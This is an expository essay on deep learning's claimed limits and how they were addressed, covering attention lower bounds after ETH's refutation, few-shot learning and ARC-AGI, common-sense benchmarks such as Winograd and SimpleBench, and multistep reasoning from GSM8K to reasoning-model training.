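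*Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) gives a small example of the first step with three clauses: "*x*₁ or *y*₁", "not *x*₁ or *y*₂", and "*x*₂ or not *y*₁". Setting *x*₁ to false and *x*₂ to true leaves only the first clause unsatisfied, so the row is 1, 0, 0. Setting *y*₁ to true and *y*₂ to false leaves the second and third unsatisfied, so the row is 0, 1, 1. The rows have no 1 in the same position, so the two assignments together satisfy all three clauses.

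In October 2026 AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently disproved ETH. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that OpenAI's algorithm solves *k*-SAT, for every fixed *k*, in roughly 2^(*v* log log *v* / √(log *v*)) time. The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *v*, which contradicts ETH. SETH is also false, since it implies ETH. OpenAI published a machine-checked proof of a slightly weaker bound that is still enough to refute ETH. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had an elementary 18-page proof by late November.

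The statement "if SETH is true, attention needs about *n*² steps" is still a valid theorem, but its premise no longer holds, so it gives no reason to believe the conclusion. This doesn't provide a fast attention algorithm, because the two steps turn fast attention into fast SAT and don't work in reverse. Even the SAT algorithm has no practical use so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

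One can still make a weaker case for the attention bound by dropping the first step and conjecturing that finding orthogonal pairs takes about *n*² steps. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, notes that this conjecture is still open and that the best known algorithms improve only slightly on comparing every pair. Chukhin also proves a version of it, without assuming any hypothesis, for circuits of fixed depth built from AND and OR gates, but ordinary computers are not limited to such circuits.

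Without SETH behind it, the conjecture deserves less confidence now than it did in September 2026 if it depends mainly on a record of failed attempts to do better. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) includes a two-year-old draft that discusses two similar conjectures: that finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero takes about *n*² steps, and that finding all shortest paths in a network takes about *n*³. The first reason the draft gives for believing them is that many people had tried and failed to do better. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) then refuted both, with running times of *n*^1.9992 and *n*^2.9995 for numbers of moderate size. The gains are tiny, but the conjectures ruled out even gains of that size.

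Researchers are already looking for new premises. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) return to a weaker hypothesis from 1990 and show that it preserves many results based on ETH, with slightly smaller exponents. This hypothesis is too weak to restore the quadratic bound by the route above, because a somewhat faster search for orthogonal pairs would still give a SAT algorithm far slower than those the hypothesis excludes. They also point out that a relative of SETH, for clauses of unlimited length, remains open. The first step above works for clauses of any length, so this relative of SETH could still support a quadratic bound when the rows are long.

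Even if the premise is true, the bound can sometimes be avoided. It applies only to the hardest inputs, and only when the number of coordinates in each query and key grows with the length of the text. *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (Huang and Chen, 2026) gives an algorithm whose running time is close to linear for two or three coordinates and grows as *n*^(4/3) for four or five. The advantage shrinks quickly as the number of coordinates rises, and at 128, a common size in language models, the paper's formula gives an exponent of about 1.97. Fast approximations also exist when the numbers in the queries and keys are small, but such small numbers make attention spread its weight almost evenly, which defeats much of its purpose.

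The larger way around the lower bound is to stop computing full attention. *Debunking claims about subquadratic attention* points out that the computation needed by the language model designs Mamba and RWKV grows only linearly with the length of the text, while DeepSeek's sparse attention takes less computation than the usual kind but is still quadratic. The lower bound doesn't apply to Mamba or RWKV, and only tests can show whether they use a long text as well as a transformer does.

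## Few-shot learning: closed for familiar kinds of task by scaling

In the 2010s a neural network usually needed hundreds or thousands of labelled examples to learn what a person picks up from one or two. Lake and colleagues put "learning-to-learn" on their 2016 list for this reason, and Marcus's 2018 list began with the need for data. One-shot learning is few-shot learning with a single example.

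### One drawing of each letter

Researchers mostly measured the gap with Omniglot, a dataset that Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum published in 2015. It contains 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. In its main task, a person or program sees one drawing of each of 20 characters from an unfamiliar alphabet, then matches a new drawing to one of them. People got 4.5% wrong. A standard image network of the time got 13.5% wrong, even after training on 30 other alphabets. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum's own program, which was not a neural network, got 3.3% wrong. It worked out which pen strokes could have produced each drawing, then calculated how well the same strokes explained the new one.

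Networks caught up by training on the test with a new set of characters each round, so they learned how to compare drawings rather than what particular characters look like. Some of the early results overstated progress. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019), in *The Omniglot challenge*, complained that researchers had adopted easier versions of the task. Most of them mixed characters from different alphabets, which are easier to tell apart, as *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) points out. That paper's network beat the human score on the harder version, and *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for True One-Shot Concept Learning* (2024) describes deep learning as close to optimal at one-shot classification.

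Omniglot has four other tasks, including splitting a character into strokes and inventing new characters that would suit an alphabet. Networks had made less progress on these by 2019, and no single model could do all the tasks. Even the successful classifiers were narrow, because someone had to design suitable training for each new type of task.

### GPT-3

In 2020 a language model acquired this skill for many tasks without being trained specifically for any of them. Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI trained eight transformers, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and called the largest GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) compares them in three conditions. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, a one-shot prompt adds one solved example, and a few-shot prompt adds as many as fit, usually 10 to 100. The weights stay the same throughout, so anything the model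 learns comes from the prompt, which is called in-context learning.

On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, GPT-3 averaged 71.8 with 32 examples per task. That was slightly more than the 69.0 averaged by BERT-Large, an older model that researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) on thousands of examples, but well below the best fine-tuned model's 89.0.

GPT-3 also failed completely on some tasks. When asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4%, where guessing gives 50%. But when given the definition of an invented word and asked to use it in a sentence, it usually wrote a sensible one. This task is almost the same as Marcus's "schmister" example, which he had published two years earlier.

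The strongest evidence for scaling came from comparing the eight models, which shared a design and training method. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, few-shot scores rose faster with size than zero-shot scores did, so larger models gained more from the same examples. On two-digit addition, the 13-billion-parameter model was right about half the time and GPT-3 nearly always. These results refute the claim that scaling alone could not produce few-shot learning, at least for tasks resembling something in the training text. They don't refute the claim that networks need too much data in total, since GPT-3 was trained on thousands of times as many words as a person hears while growing up.

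### How examples in a prompt can teach a task

Suppose a prompt lists "The train was late: blue", "Lovely meal: red" and "The room was filthy:". A capable model infers that blue marks complaints and continues with "blue". It turns each token into a list of numbers, and attention in each layer adds information from earlier tokens. At the final colon, the model has to find earlier examples that resemble the current one and use their labels.

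The best-understood mechanism for few-shot learning is the induction head, which continues a repeated pattern. Heads are the units that carry out attention in parallel within each layer. If a text has mentioned "Ada Quelp" and now reaches "Ada" again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Quelp" next.

1. A head in an early layer has already stored, at each token, which token came before it. The entry for "Quelp" therefore records that it followed "Ada".
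2. At the second "Ada", a head in a later layer searches for tokens that followed an "Ada", finds "Quelp", and makes it the likely next token.

The colour prompt needs a looser match, since "filthy" has not appeared before and the model has to recognise it as another complaint.

Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2022 that induction heads form during a short period early in training, just as the model abruptly gets better at using earlier text. One-layer models can't form these heads and show no such jump. In small models, removing the heads removed most of the ability. For large models, the evidence was mainly that the two changes coincide. The researchers also measured how much better a model predicts later tokens than earlier ones, not how well it learns a labelling task. In 2025, Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt tested labelling and similar tasks by switching off heads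 in 12 models. Accuracy depended less on induction heads than on other heads that build a compact representation of the task. Many of these had started out as induction heads, so the simple copying that induction heads do may be a stage in their development.

Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed a more abstract account in 2021. They suggested that a model has already learned many tasks from its training text, and uses the examples to infer which one it faces:

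p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt), summed over all tasks.

GPT-3's results on the quiz benchmark TriviaQA fit this well. Its accuracy rose from 64.3% with no examples to 71.2% with several, even though the examples were about other questions and couldn't have taught it the answers. A 2022 study by Sewon Min and colleagues also supports this. They replaced the labels in the examples with random ones, and accuracy barely fell. The examples' subject and format were apparently enough to identify the task.

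Jerry Wei and colleagues got a different result in 2023 when they reversed the labels in the prompt, so that praise was labeled "negative". Small models kept using the ordinary labels, but the largest ones mostly followed the reversed ones. The inference account can explain this too, although it looks like real learning. If the ordinary task starts out 99 times as likely as the reversed one, and each example is ten times as likely under the reversed task, then after three examples the reversed task is about ten times as likely as the ordinary one. Because the account fits both results, it is hard to refute unless someone measures the starting odds separately.

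A third proposal is that attention imitates training. Suppose the prompt contains pairs of numbers *x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ that follow a rule *y* = *wx*. Gradient descent, the usual training method, starts at *w* = 0 and reduces the squared error ½Σ(*wx*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)². One step of size *η* sets *w* to *η*Σ*x*ᵢ*y*ᵢ, so the prediction for a new *x* is *η*Σ*y*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ*x*). A simplified attention layer can compute exactly this by giving each example the score *x*ᵢ*x* and adding up the *y*ᵢ, weighted by these scores and scaled by *η*. With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), *η* = 0.2 and *x* = 3, the result is 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6, which matches the rule *y* = 2*x*.

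Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2023 that small transformers trained on such problems compute something very close to this. The evidence for ordinary language models is much weaker. The sum doesn't depend on the order of the examples, but Yao Lu and colleagues had found that reordering them could move a model's accuracy from near the best to near chance. Gradient descent on one example at a time would depend on order, so this finding doesn't rule out every version of the idea.

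### New rules in a supplied text

If models only pick out tasks they already know, they should do badly when the rules are new. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues tested this with Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. They gave models a grammar book, a word list and some sample translations. Google reported in 2024 that Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the whole book in its prompt, translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Seth Aycock and colleagues then tested the book's parts separately and found that nearly all the benefit came from its example sentences, not its explanations of grammar. The model had learned from the text, but mostly from examples, as GPT-3 did.

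Tencent's CL-bench, from February 2026, is a harder test. Its 1,899 tasks depend on rules, manuals and data that experts invented or altered so that a model must learn them from the prompt. The best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. An answer has to meet every one of about 17 criteria, so a model could meet 92% of the criteria across the test and still get a score this low. Much stronger models have appeared since.

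### Puzzles built to be new

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, designed the best-known test of learning from a few examples when the task is unfamiliar. In 2019 he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, and solving them requires only a young child's knowledge of objects, shapes and counting. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. Chollet wrote in 2019 that no existing machine learning technique seemed able to approach the test.

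Scaling made very little difference. GPT-3 scored 0% and GPT-4o, four years later, about 5%. Contest entrants did better with test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights on the examples in each new puzzle. ARC Prize (2024) reported that the top score rose from 33% to 55.5% that year. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Language models without reasoning training still did badly in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

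The second version, from March 2025, uses the same format with rules that take people about 300 seconds to work out instead of 30. The third, from March 2026, replaces the grids with small video games that come with no instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. For each level, the score compares the number of actions a good human player needed, *h*, with the number the AI took, *a*:

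level score = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²

An AI that needs 100 actions where the human needed 10 gets 1% for that level. Later levels count for more, and a cap stops very efficient play on some levels from making up for unfinished ones.

The 2025 scores below come from Chollet and colleagues. The July 2026 scores come from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the September scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December scores from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

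| Version | Date | System | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Nov 2025 | Best contest entry | 24% | $0.20 per puzzle |
| 2 | Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 per puzzle |
| 2 | Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, with software that checks and revises answers | 54% | $31 per puzzle |
| 2 | Dec 2026 | Best contest entry | 91.25% | Not listed |
| 3 | Mar 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Not listed |
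| 3 | Jul 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Not listed |
| 3 | Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | 62.7% | $26,000 in all |
| 3 | Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, keeping its reasoning | 99.9% | $19,000 in all |
| 3 | Dec 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, standard set-up | 81.2% | Not listed |
| 3 | Dec 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, keeping its reasoning | 100% | Not listed |

Scores on the third version rose from almost zero to almost perfect in under six months. The test software was partly responsible for the low starting score. In the standard set-up, a model can pass notes to its next turn but loses the rest of its reasoning. OpenAI complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that this held GPT-5.6 Sol back. A person playing the games doesn't forget their train of thought after every move, so the set-up that preserves reasoning seems the fairer comparison. GPT-6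 Astra also cost less in that set-up, at roughly $340 per game.

The ARC Prize Foundation found that software written for particular games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. Zeng and colleagues' 99% is also for the public games, which are easier and which programmers can study in advance. NVIDIA (2026) reported raising Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% with an agent system that it describes as general-purpose.

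### Whether models learn or recognise

Chollet and colleagues argued in January 2026 that AI reasoning is still tied to knowledge. They said reasoning models do well where the training data covers a subject and a computer can check the answers, while people can reason without such coverage. They noticed that when Gemini 3 was given a puzzle as plain numbers, it wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. Those are the official ARC colours, but the prompt didn't mention ARC or any colours. A developer could also have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the working until few possible puzzles were really new to it. Chollet and colleagues couldn't tell whether any developer had done this on purpose, or how much it helped.

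The third version is a reasonable test of that explanation, because the foundation deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones. GPT-6 Astra still used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize reports that the model wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules, in its own shorthand, and used them to plan. That looks much more like working out a game than remembering it. But developers had five months to train on games of the same general kind, so the result is less decisive than the same score would have been in March.

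The contrast with people is also overstated, because human reasoning depends on familiar content too, though perhaps less than a model's does. In a card puzzle that Peter Wason devised in 1966, people choose which cards to turn over to check a rule. Usually fewer than one in five choose correctly when the rule is about letters and numbers, but most do when a rule of the same form is about beer and the drinking age.

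In January Chollet and his colleagues made a broader claim, that machines able to adapt efficiently enough to invent paradigm-shifting ideas "remain firmly within the realm of science fiction". In its April report, the foundation called them "still well outside our reach". Faisal reports that in December the organisers cited AI proofs, including one of the Riemann hypothesis, as products of the same skills that ARC-AGI-3 measures. They plan a fourth version for early 2027 that will require solvers to come up with new ideas rather than apply known ones.

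### Dating the closure

The few-shot learning gap on familiar kinds of task was still open in 2020, when GPT-3 was released, because GPT-3 was far behind the best fine-tuned models. By 2023 the largest models also passed altered tests, such as ones with reversed labels, and millions of people were giving chatbots new tasks with an example or two. Other parts of the gap have different dates.

| Part of the gap | Declared | Closed | Route |
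|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of task | 2016–2018 | About 2023 | Scaling |
| Recognising a new character from one drawing | 2015 | 2021 | Practice on similar tasks and a new network design |
| New grid puzzles | 2019 | Version 1 in 2024, version 2 in 2026 | Reasoning training and test-time training |
| New games without instructions | 2026 | 2026, on the benchmark | Better reasoning models that keep their working |
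| Learning from little data in total | 2018 | Open | None yet |

For the last row, Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from scratch on about a thousand puzzles, and it scored 7% on the second version of ARC-AGI. By December 2026, another small model trained from scratch had reached 35.69% on the second version's public leaderboard. Progress was fast, but that score is well below the contest winner's. Comparing these models with people is also difficult, because people bring prior knowledge to their first ARC puzzle. Whatever a model learns from a prompt, by any of these routes, is lost when the conversation ends unless someone saves it.

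## Common sense: successive lists of failures and what became of them

Common sense is what nearly every adult knows about objects, people and time without having studied it, such as that a wet towel is heavier than a dry one, or that dead people don't go to work. For decades many AI researchers thought someone would have to type this knowledge in. They reasoned, as LeCun did in his table example, that nobody bothers to write such things down. An encyclopedia gives the date of Napoleon's death but doesn't mention that he issued no orders afterwards.

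Douglas Lenat started the largest attempt, Cyc, in 1984. His staff wrote statements in a formal logic, such as that a person does nothing after dying, and a program drew conclusions from them by deduction. By 2017 Cyc had about 24.5 million statements, the product of more than a thousand person-years. Lenat expected Cyc to eventually have enough knowledge to learn most of the rest by reading. It had some commercial uses but never reached that point. Marcus's 2018 call for new tools for common sense was in this tradition, though he didn't necessarily want millions of handwritten rules.

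### A test made of pronouns

In 2011 Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge as a way to measure common sense. Its best-known sentence is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." Here "it" refers to the trophy, but changing "large" to "small" makes it refer to the suitcase. Grammar can't explain the switch, since both sentences have the same structure. The reader has to know that an object fits in a container only if it is smaller than the space inside.

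The test uses one sentence from each pair, picked at random. Any rule that ignores the changed word, such as "choose the nearest noun", is therefore right half the time on average. Levesque also ruled out pairs whose wording gave away the answer. A sentence about a racecar passing a school bus because it was going so fast is unsuitable, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) report in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the pairs, wrote about three an hour. The version researchers mostly used has 273 sentences.

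At the only competition, in 2016, the best of six systems got 58% on similar pronoun questions. In May 2019 Vid Kocijan and colleagues reached 72.5% on the 273 sentences, and another team reached 90.1% that November. Both teams took a language model trained on ordinary text and fine-tuned it on pronoun problems.

Researchers had already started building harder tests. For WinoGrande, crowd workers wrote about 44,000 sentences, and a program threw out those that simple classifiers could solve, leaving 12,282. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible of four endings to a short description. A machine wrote the wrong endings, and the designers kept the ones that fooled other models but not people.

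| Benchmark | People | Early model score | Later model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd (2011) | 92.1%, on about half the set | 57.1% (2018) | 90.1% (November 2019) |
| WinoGrande (2019) | 94% | 79.1% (2019) | 91.3% (2021) |
| HellaSwag (2019) | 95.6% | 47.3% (2019) | 95.3% (GPT-4, March 2023) |

Some of these gains came from statistical cues. One team found that 37 of the 273 Winograd sentences can be solved by word association, such as roofs being things people repair. Those 37 can't explain much by themselves, because a system that got them right and guessed the rest would score about 57%. Yanai Elazar and colleagues argued in 2021 that lenient scoring, subtler cues and leaked knowledge accounted for much of the remaining progress. When they corrected for these, scores fell significantly.

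Their analysis covered fine-tuned models, but GPT-3 scored 88.3% without fine-tuning. OpenAI found 132 of the schemas in GPT-3's training text, but the model's accuracy was only 2.6 points lower on those that didn't seem to be there. HellaSwag may be a worse test of common sense. In 2025, Pavel Chizhov and colleagues replaced its descriptions with meaningless filler text, and models still chose the same ending as before more than 65% of the time.

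Kocijan and colleagues, who include Marcus, concluded that the challenge had been beaten without anyone solving common sense. This objection was on record before any system succeeded, so raising it was not moving the goalposts. In February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis by email that engineers would find "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" for this one type of sentence. The paper's suggestions for better tests are more awkward for the sceptics. It proposed answering open questions about a long document, or carrying out a new task from verbal instructions, and both are now ordinary uses of a chatbot.

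### Marcus's examples, and what later models did with them

Much of the argument about common sense has relied on lists of embarrassing answers, because benchmarks change slowly. Marcus published one such list about GPT-2 in January 2020, including items about clothes at the dry cleaners and frogs on a log. That August, Marcus and Davis published another about GPT-3. In its best-known item, someone adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continues the story by saying that the drinker dies.

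Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reviewed this history in February 2025. By his account, a later version of GPT-3 got most of the GPT-2 list right, and GPT-4 got most of the GPT-3 list right. GPT-3 had barely improved on Marcus and Davis's full set of prompts between 2020 and 2022, so most of the gain on the GPT-3 list probably came with GPT-4.

Todd was responding to a new set of failures. Marcus had asked the free version of ChatGPT, which ran GPT-4o, for a table of US states with their population, area and median income, and it left several states out. Todd gave the same request to o1, a reasoning model that cost $20 a month, and it listed all 50 states and added a column for population density. Marcus had then asked for the number of vowels in the names of Canadian provinces. Todd asked o1 to count the vowels in the state names instead, and it did that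 correctly too.

This was a casual check. Todd admitted that the table probably still contained some wrong figures, and retests of known failures tend to make a model look better than it is. Still, a model that lists all 50 states has clearly done better than one that missed several. Filling in a table of median incomes takes care and a good memory, but not much common sense. Between 2020 and 2025, Marcus's examples had shifted from things any child knows to clerical work that many adults would get wrong without looking up the figures.

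Marcus had in effect answered this kind of recheck a year earlier. In March 2024, in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, he reviewed his own "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" and found little to change apart from "updating the examples". In his view, the examples illustrate deeper problems, and a model that gets them right, perhaps because its developer trained on them, gives no evidence that it will get the next hundred right. He held that scaling had "undeniably helped" but had not solved any of the problems he had named.

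These two positions predict different results on unpublished questions. A third party could test them by writing a few hundred questions of the kinds on Marcus's lists after a model is released, giving them to the model and to ordinary people, and reporting every answer. The model should do much worse on the new questions than on the old ones if it has merely absorbed the old examples, and about equally well on both if it has the general ability.

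Counting how many questions a critic has to try before finding a failure would also help. In 2020 GPT-3 failed more than half of the prompts that Marcus and Davis tried. If a critic now had to try fifty questions to find a failure, the failure would still be real, but it would support a claim about reliability rather than one about a missing faculty.

### Sotala's list

In *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs for AGI* (April 2025), Kaj Sotala wrote that a later model getting every item on his list of failures right would not change his mind at all, because he expected that AI companies might fix the failures as soon as they read about them. He put weight instead on the fact that models with so much training had not already worked out tasks this easy.

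His main example was a sliding puzzle with six named pieces and three empty squares on a three-by-three grid. He asked five models for the shortest way to rearrange the pieces. They moved pieces diagonally, which the rules forbid, and in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer pieces vanished and came back. GPT-4.5 gave the minimum as 30 moves, but the right answer is 15. The pieces start 2, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 3 squares from their destinations, a total of 15, so no solution can be shorter, and a 15-move solution exists.

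Other items came from ordinary use, mostly writing fiction with Claude. These are closer to what people mean by common sense. In these stories, a character leaves her jacket in a closet with something in the pocket, then touches that object in her pocket later in the scene. Federal agents pretend to be health inspectors to get into a hospital, despite having full legal powers. A two-year-old thinks like a child of at least four. Outside fiction, o1 kept losing at tic-tac-toe to the same trick.

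Sotala suspected that models find the closest familiar pattern and fill in the details without looking hard at the specific case. For example, undercover investigators in stories usually wear disguises, so the model gave these investigators disguises too. This explanation fits the examples well, but it would fit almost any mistake. People also do this, as Sotala did when he decided to play a video game during a power cut.

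One reader gave the puzzle to o3, a newer reasoning model, which solved it by writing a program that searches every position reachable in one move, then two, and so on. Claude had done the same for Sotala when he first asked it how to approach such puzzles in general. So the models could use the right method but didn't always do so, which is a smaller deficiency than being unable to use it.

The discussion changed Sotala's mind on one point. He had been about 70% confident that reasoning models wouldn't change the overall picture, and he lowered that to 30% at most. He also said it would count against his view if scaling once again improved generalisation as fast as it used to. That is a better test than his list, because a developer can't pass it by training a model on a sliding puzzle.

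### Trick questions that nobody has published

SimpleBench comes closest to the neutral test described above, since its makers keep most of the questions private. One of the few public ones asks how many whole ice cubes are left in a frying pan after someone drops them in while frying an egg. The answer is zero because the cubes have melted, although the question looks like an arithmetic problem. The test has 213 questions about space, time and social situations, each with six options, and the score is averaged over five runs (Epoch AI, *SimpleBench*).

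The 2024 and 2025 scores below come from SimpleBench's leaderboard. Doroshenko recorded the June 2026 score, and Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) copied the September scores from the leaderboard.

| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| | Random guessing | 16.7% |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | 17.8% |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | 41.7% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 81.9% |
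| | Average of nine people | 83.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra Pro | 86.5% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% |

On SimpleBench, GPT-4o did barely better than guessing in August 2024, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released that June, got 27.5%. Two years later the best models were slightly ahead of the human average. That average is uncertain because it comes from only nine people, who answered 25 questions each. With 225 answers, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way, even before allowing for differences between people. In 2024 an early version of the benchmark's site put the score people can reach at over 90%. This suggests that the best models are now about as good at these questions as an ordinary person, and perhaps not as good as a careful one.

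It is also unclear how much of the rise came from scaling. OpenAI's o1-preview scored more than twice as high as that version of GPT-4o, which was released only about five weeks earlier, and this suggests that reasoning training caused the gain. But GPT-4.5, a much larger model without that training, also nearly doubled GPT-4o's score, to 34.5%. And letting Claude 3.7 Sonnet think at length before answering added only 1.5 points to its score.

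*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) has since tested whether models still succeed when a question changes slightly. It uses easy questions in groups of four close variants, each group based on a question that at least one leading model had got wrong. The top five models got 96% to 98% of individual answers right. When a model had to get all four variants right on every repeat, the average fell to 85.8%. Common sense was a small part of the test, with only 16 of the 544 prompts in the category for everyday physics. Misreading images accounted for 73% of all wrong answers.

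### Dates and verdict

| Test of closure | Verdict | When | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published benchmarks | Passed, or within about three points of people | 2019 to 2023 | Larger language models, with fine-tuning for Winograd and WinoGrande |
| New or altered questions in text | Passed at the level of an average person | September 2026 | Larger models and reasoning training |
| Real use | Mostly passed in conversation, not in physical work | Open | None yet for robots |

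The common-sense gap is therefore partly closed. Models matched ordinary people on unfamiliar written questions about eight years after Marcus's 2018 statement. They learned about suitcases and melting ice mainly from text, without a hand-built database like Cyc, so the belief that people would have to enter this knowledge by hand was wrong. The last row of the table is harder to judge, because nobody has counted how often chatbots make mistakes like the pocket-and-jacket one in normal use. The gap clearly remains for robots, since none can yet be left alone to tidy an unfamiliar kitchen.

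## Multistep reasoning: closed by a new way of training

In multistep reasoning, such as splitting a bill or proving a theorem, each step depends on the results of earlier ones, so one mistake can spoil everything after it. In 2021 language models were so bad at this that two teams, both using mathematics problems, calculated that no practical increase in model size would fix it.

### GSM8K and MATH

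*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 word problems that take two to eight steps of simple arithmetic. In one of them, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. That makes 96 cookies, so each person gets 6. A bright middle school student should be able to solve every problem. The researchers, at OpenAI, fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 on 7,500 of the problems and estimated by extrapolating from the scores that a model would need about 10^16 parameters, or 57,000 times as many as GPT-3, to get 80% right. They thought models struggled because those that write one token after another "have no mechanism to correct their own errors".

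MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from high school competitions, is harder. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) reported that models got between 3.0% and 6.9% right, and that GPT-3 did worse than a version of GPT-2 with extra training on maths exercises. On a sample of 20 problems, a computer science PhD student who didn't like mathematics got 40%, and a three-time Olympiad gold medallist got 90%. On the trend at the time, a model would need about 10^35 parameters to match the PhD student. The researchers called this impractical and concluded that scaling alone wouldn't work and that progress would need "new algorithmic advancements", but they didn't claim that transformers could never solve the problems.

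Both teams also tried letting models write out their working, with opposite results. A 6-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on GSM8K scored 20.6% with working and 5.2% without. On MATH, writing a solution first made the answers slightly less accurate. Those models benefited from partial solutions written by people, but not from their own.

### Written working

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a model given a problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. After a solved example that showed only the final answer, the model replied 27. When the example included its working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. Without the working, the network had to both subtract and add before giving its answer. Once it had written down the 3, a later pass through the network only had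 to add 6.

Google's 540-billion-parameter model PaLM improved from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K with eight worked examples in the prompt and no change to its weights. The 8-billion-parameter version fell from 4.9% to 4.1%, so the method also depended on scale.

Wei and his colleagues ran two controls. In one, the model wrote a row of dots instead of reasoning steps, which gave it extra computation but no reasoning to read back. In the other, it wrote the steps after the answer. Neither did better than leaving the steps out. For these models at least, the content of the steps mattered, and the steps had to come before the answer.

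When a model writes out its working, errors compound. If each step is 95% accurate and errors are independent, a 20-step solution is right only 0.95^20 ≈ 36% of the time. In 2023 LeCun used this arithmetic to argue that models that write one token at a time will drift away from correct answers as they write more.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that wrong steps are never corrected. If the model rechecks each step and repairs four errors out of five, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and the success rate of the 20-step solution rises from 36% to 82%. Making several attempts also helps, if something can pick out a correct one. Ten independent attempts, each with a 36% chance of success, will include at least one correct solution about 99% of the time. Real errors are less independent than this, since a model that misreads a question once will often misread it again.

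Cobbe and colleagues had already trained a second model, a verifier, to judge solutions. They had the first model write 100 solutions to each problem and kept the one the verifier rated highest. This helped about as much as making the model 30 times bigger. Beyond 400 solutions the scores began to fall, because a larger pool was more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier mistakenly rated highly.

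### Training on checkable answers

Developers next trained the model itself to produce intermediate steps that lead to correct answers. OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first prominent reasoning model, in September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reinforcement learning taught it to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones, and try another approach when one wasn't working. On AIME, an exam for the best American high school students, o1 averaged 74%, compared with 12% for GPT-4o.

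OpenAI didn't publish its method, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described a similar one four months later in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started from an ordinary transformer language model and repeated these steps:

1. The model writes 16 solutions to a problem, each with working and a final answer.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the code if the task is programming. It also checks the format, but it ignores the quality of the working.
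3. Each solution gets a score equal to its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. Training makes the tokens of above-average solutions more likely and those of below-average solutions less likely, with a limit on how far one update can go.

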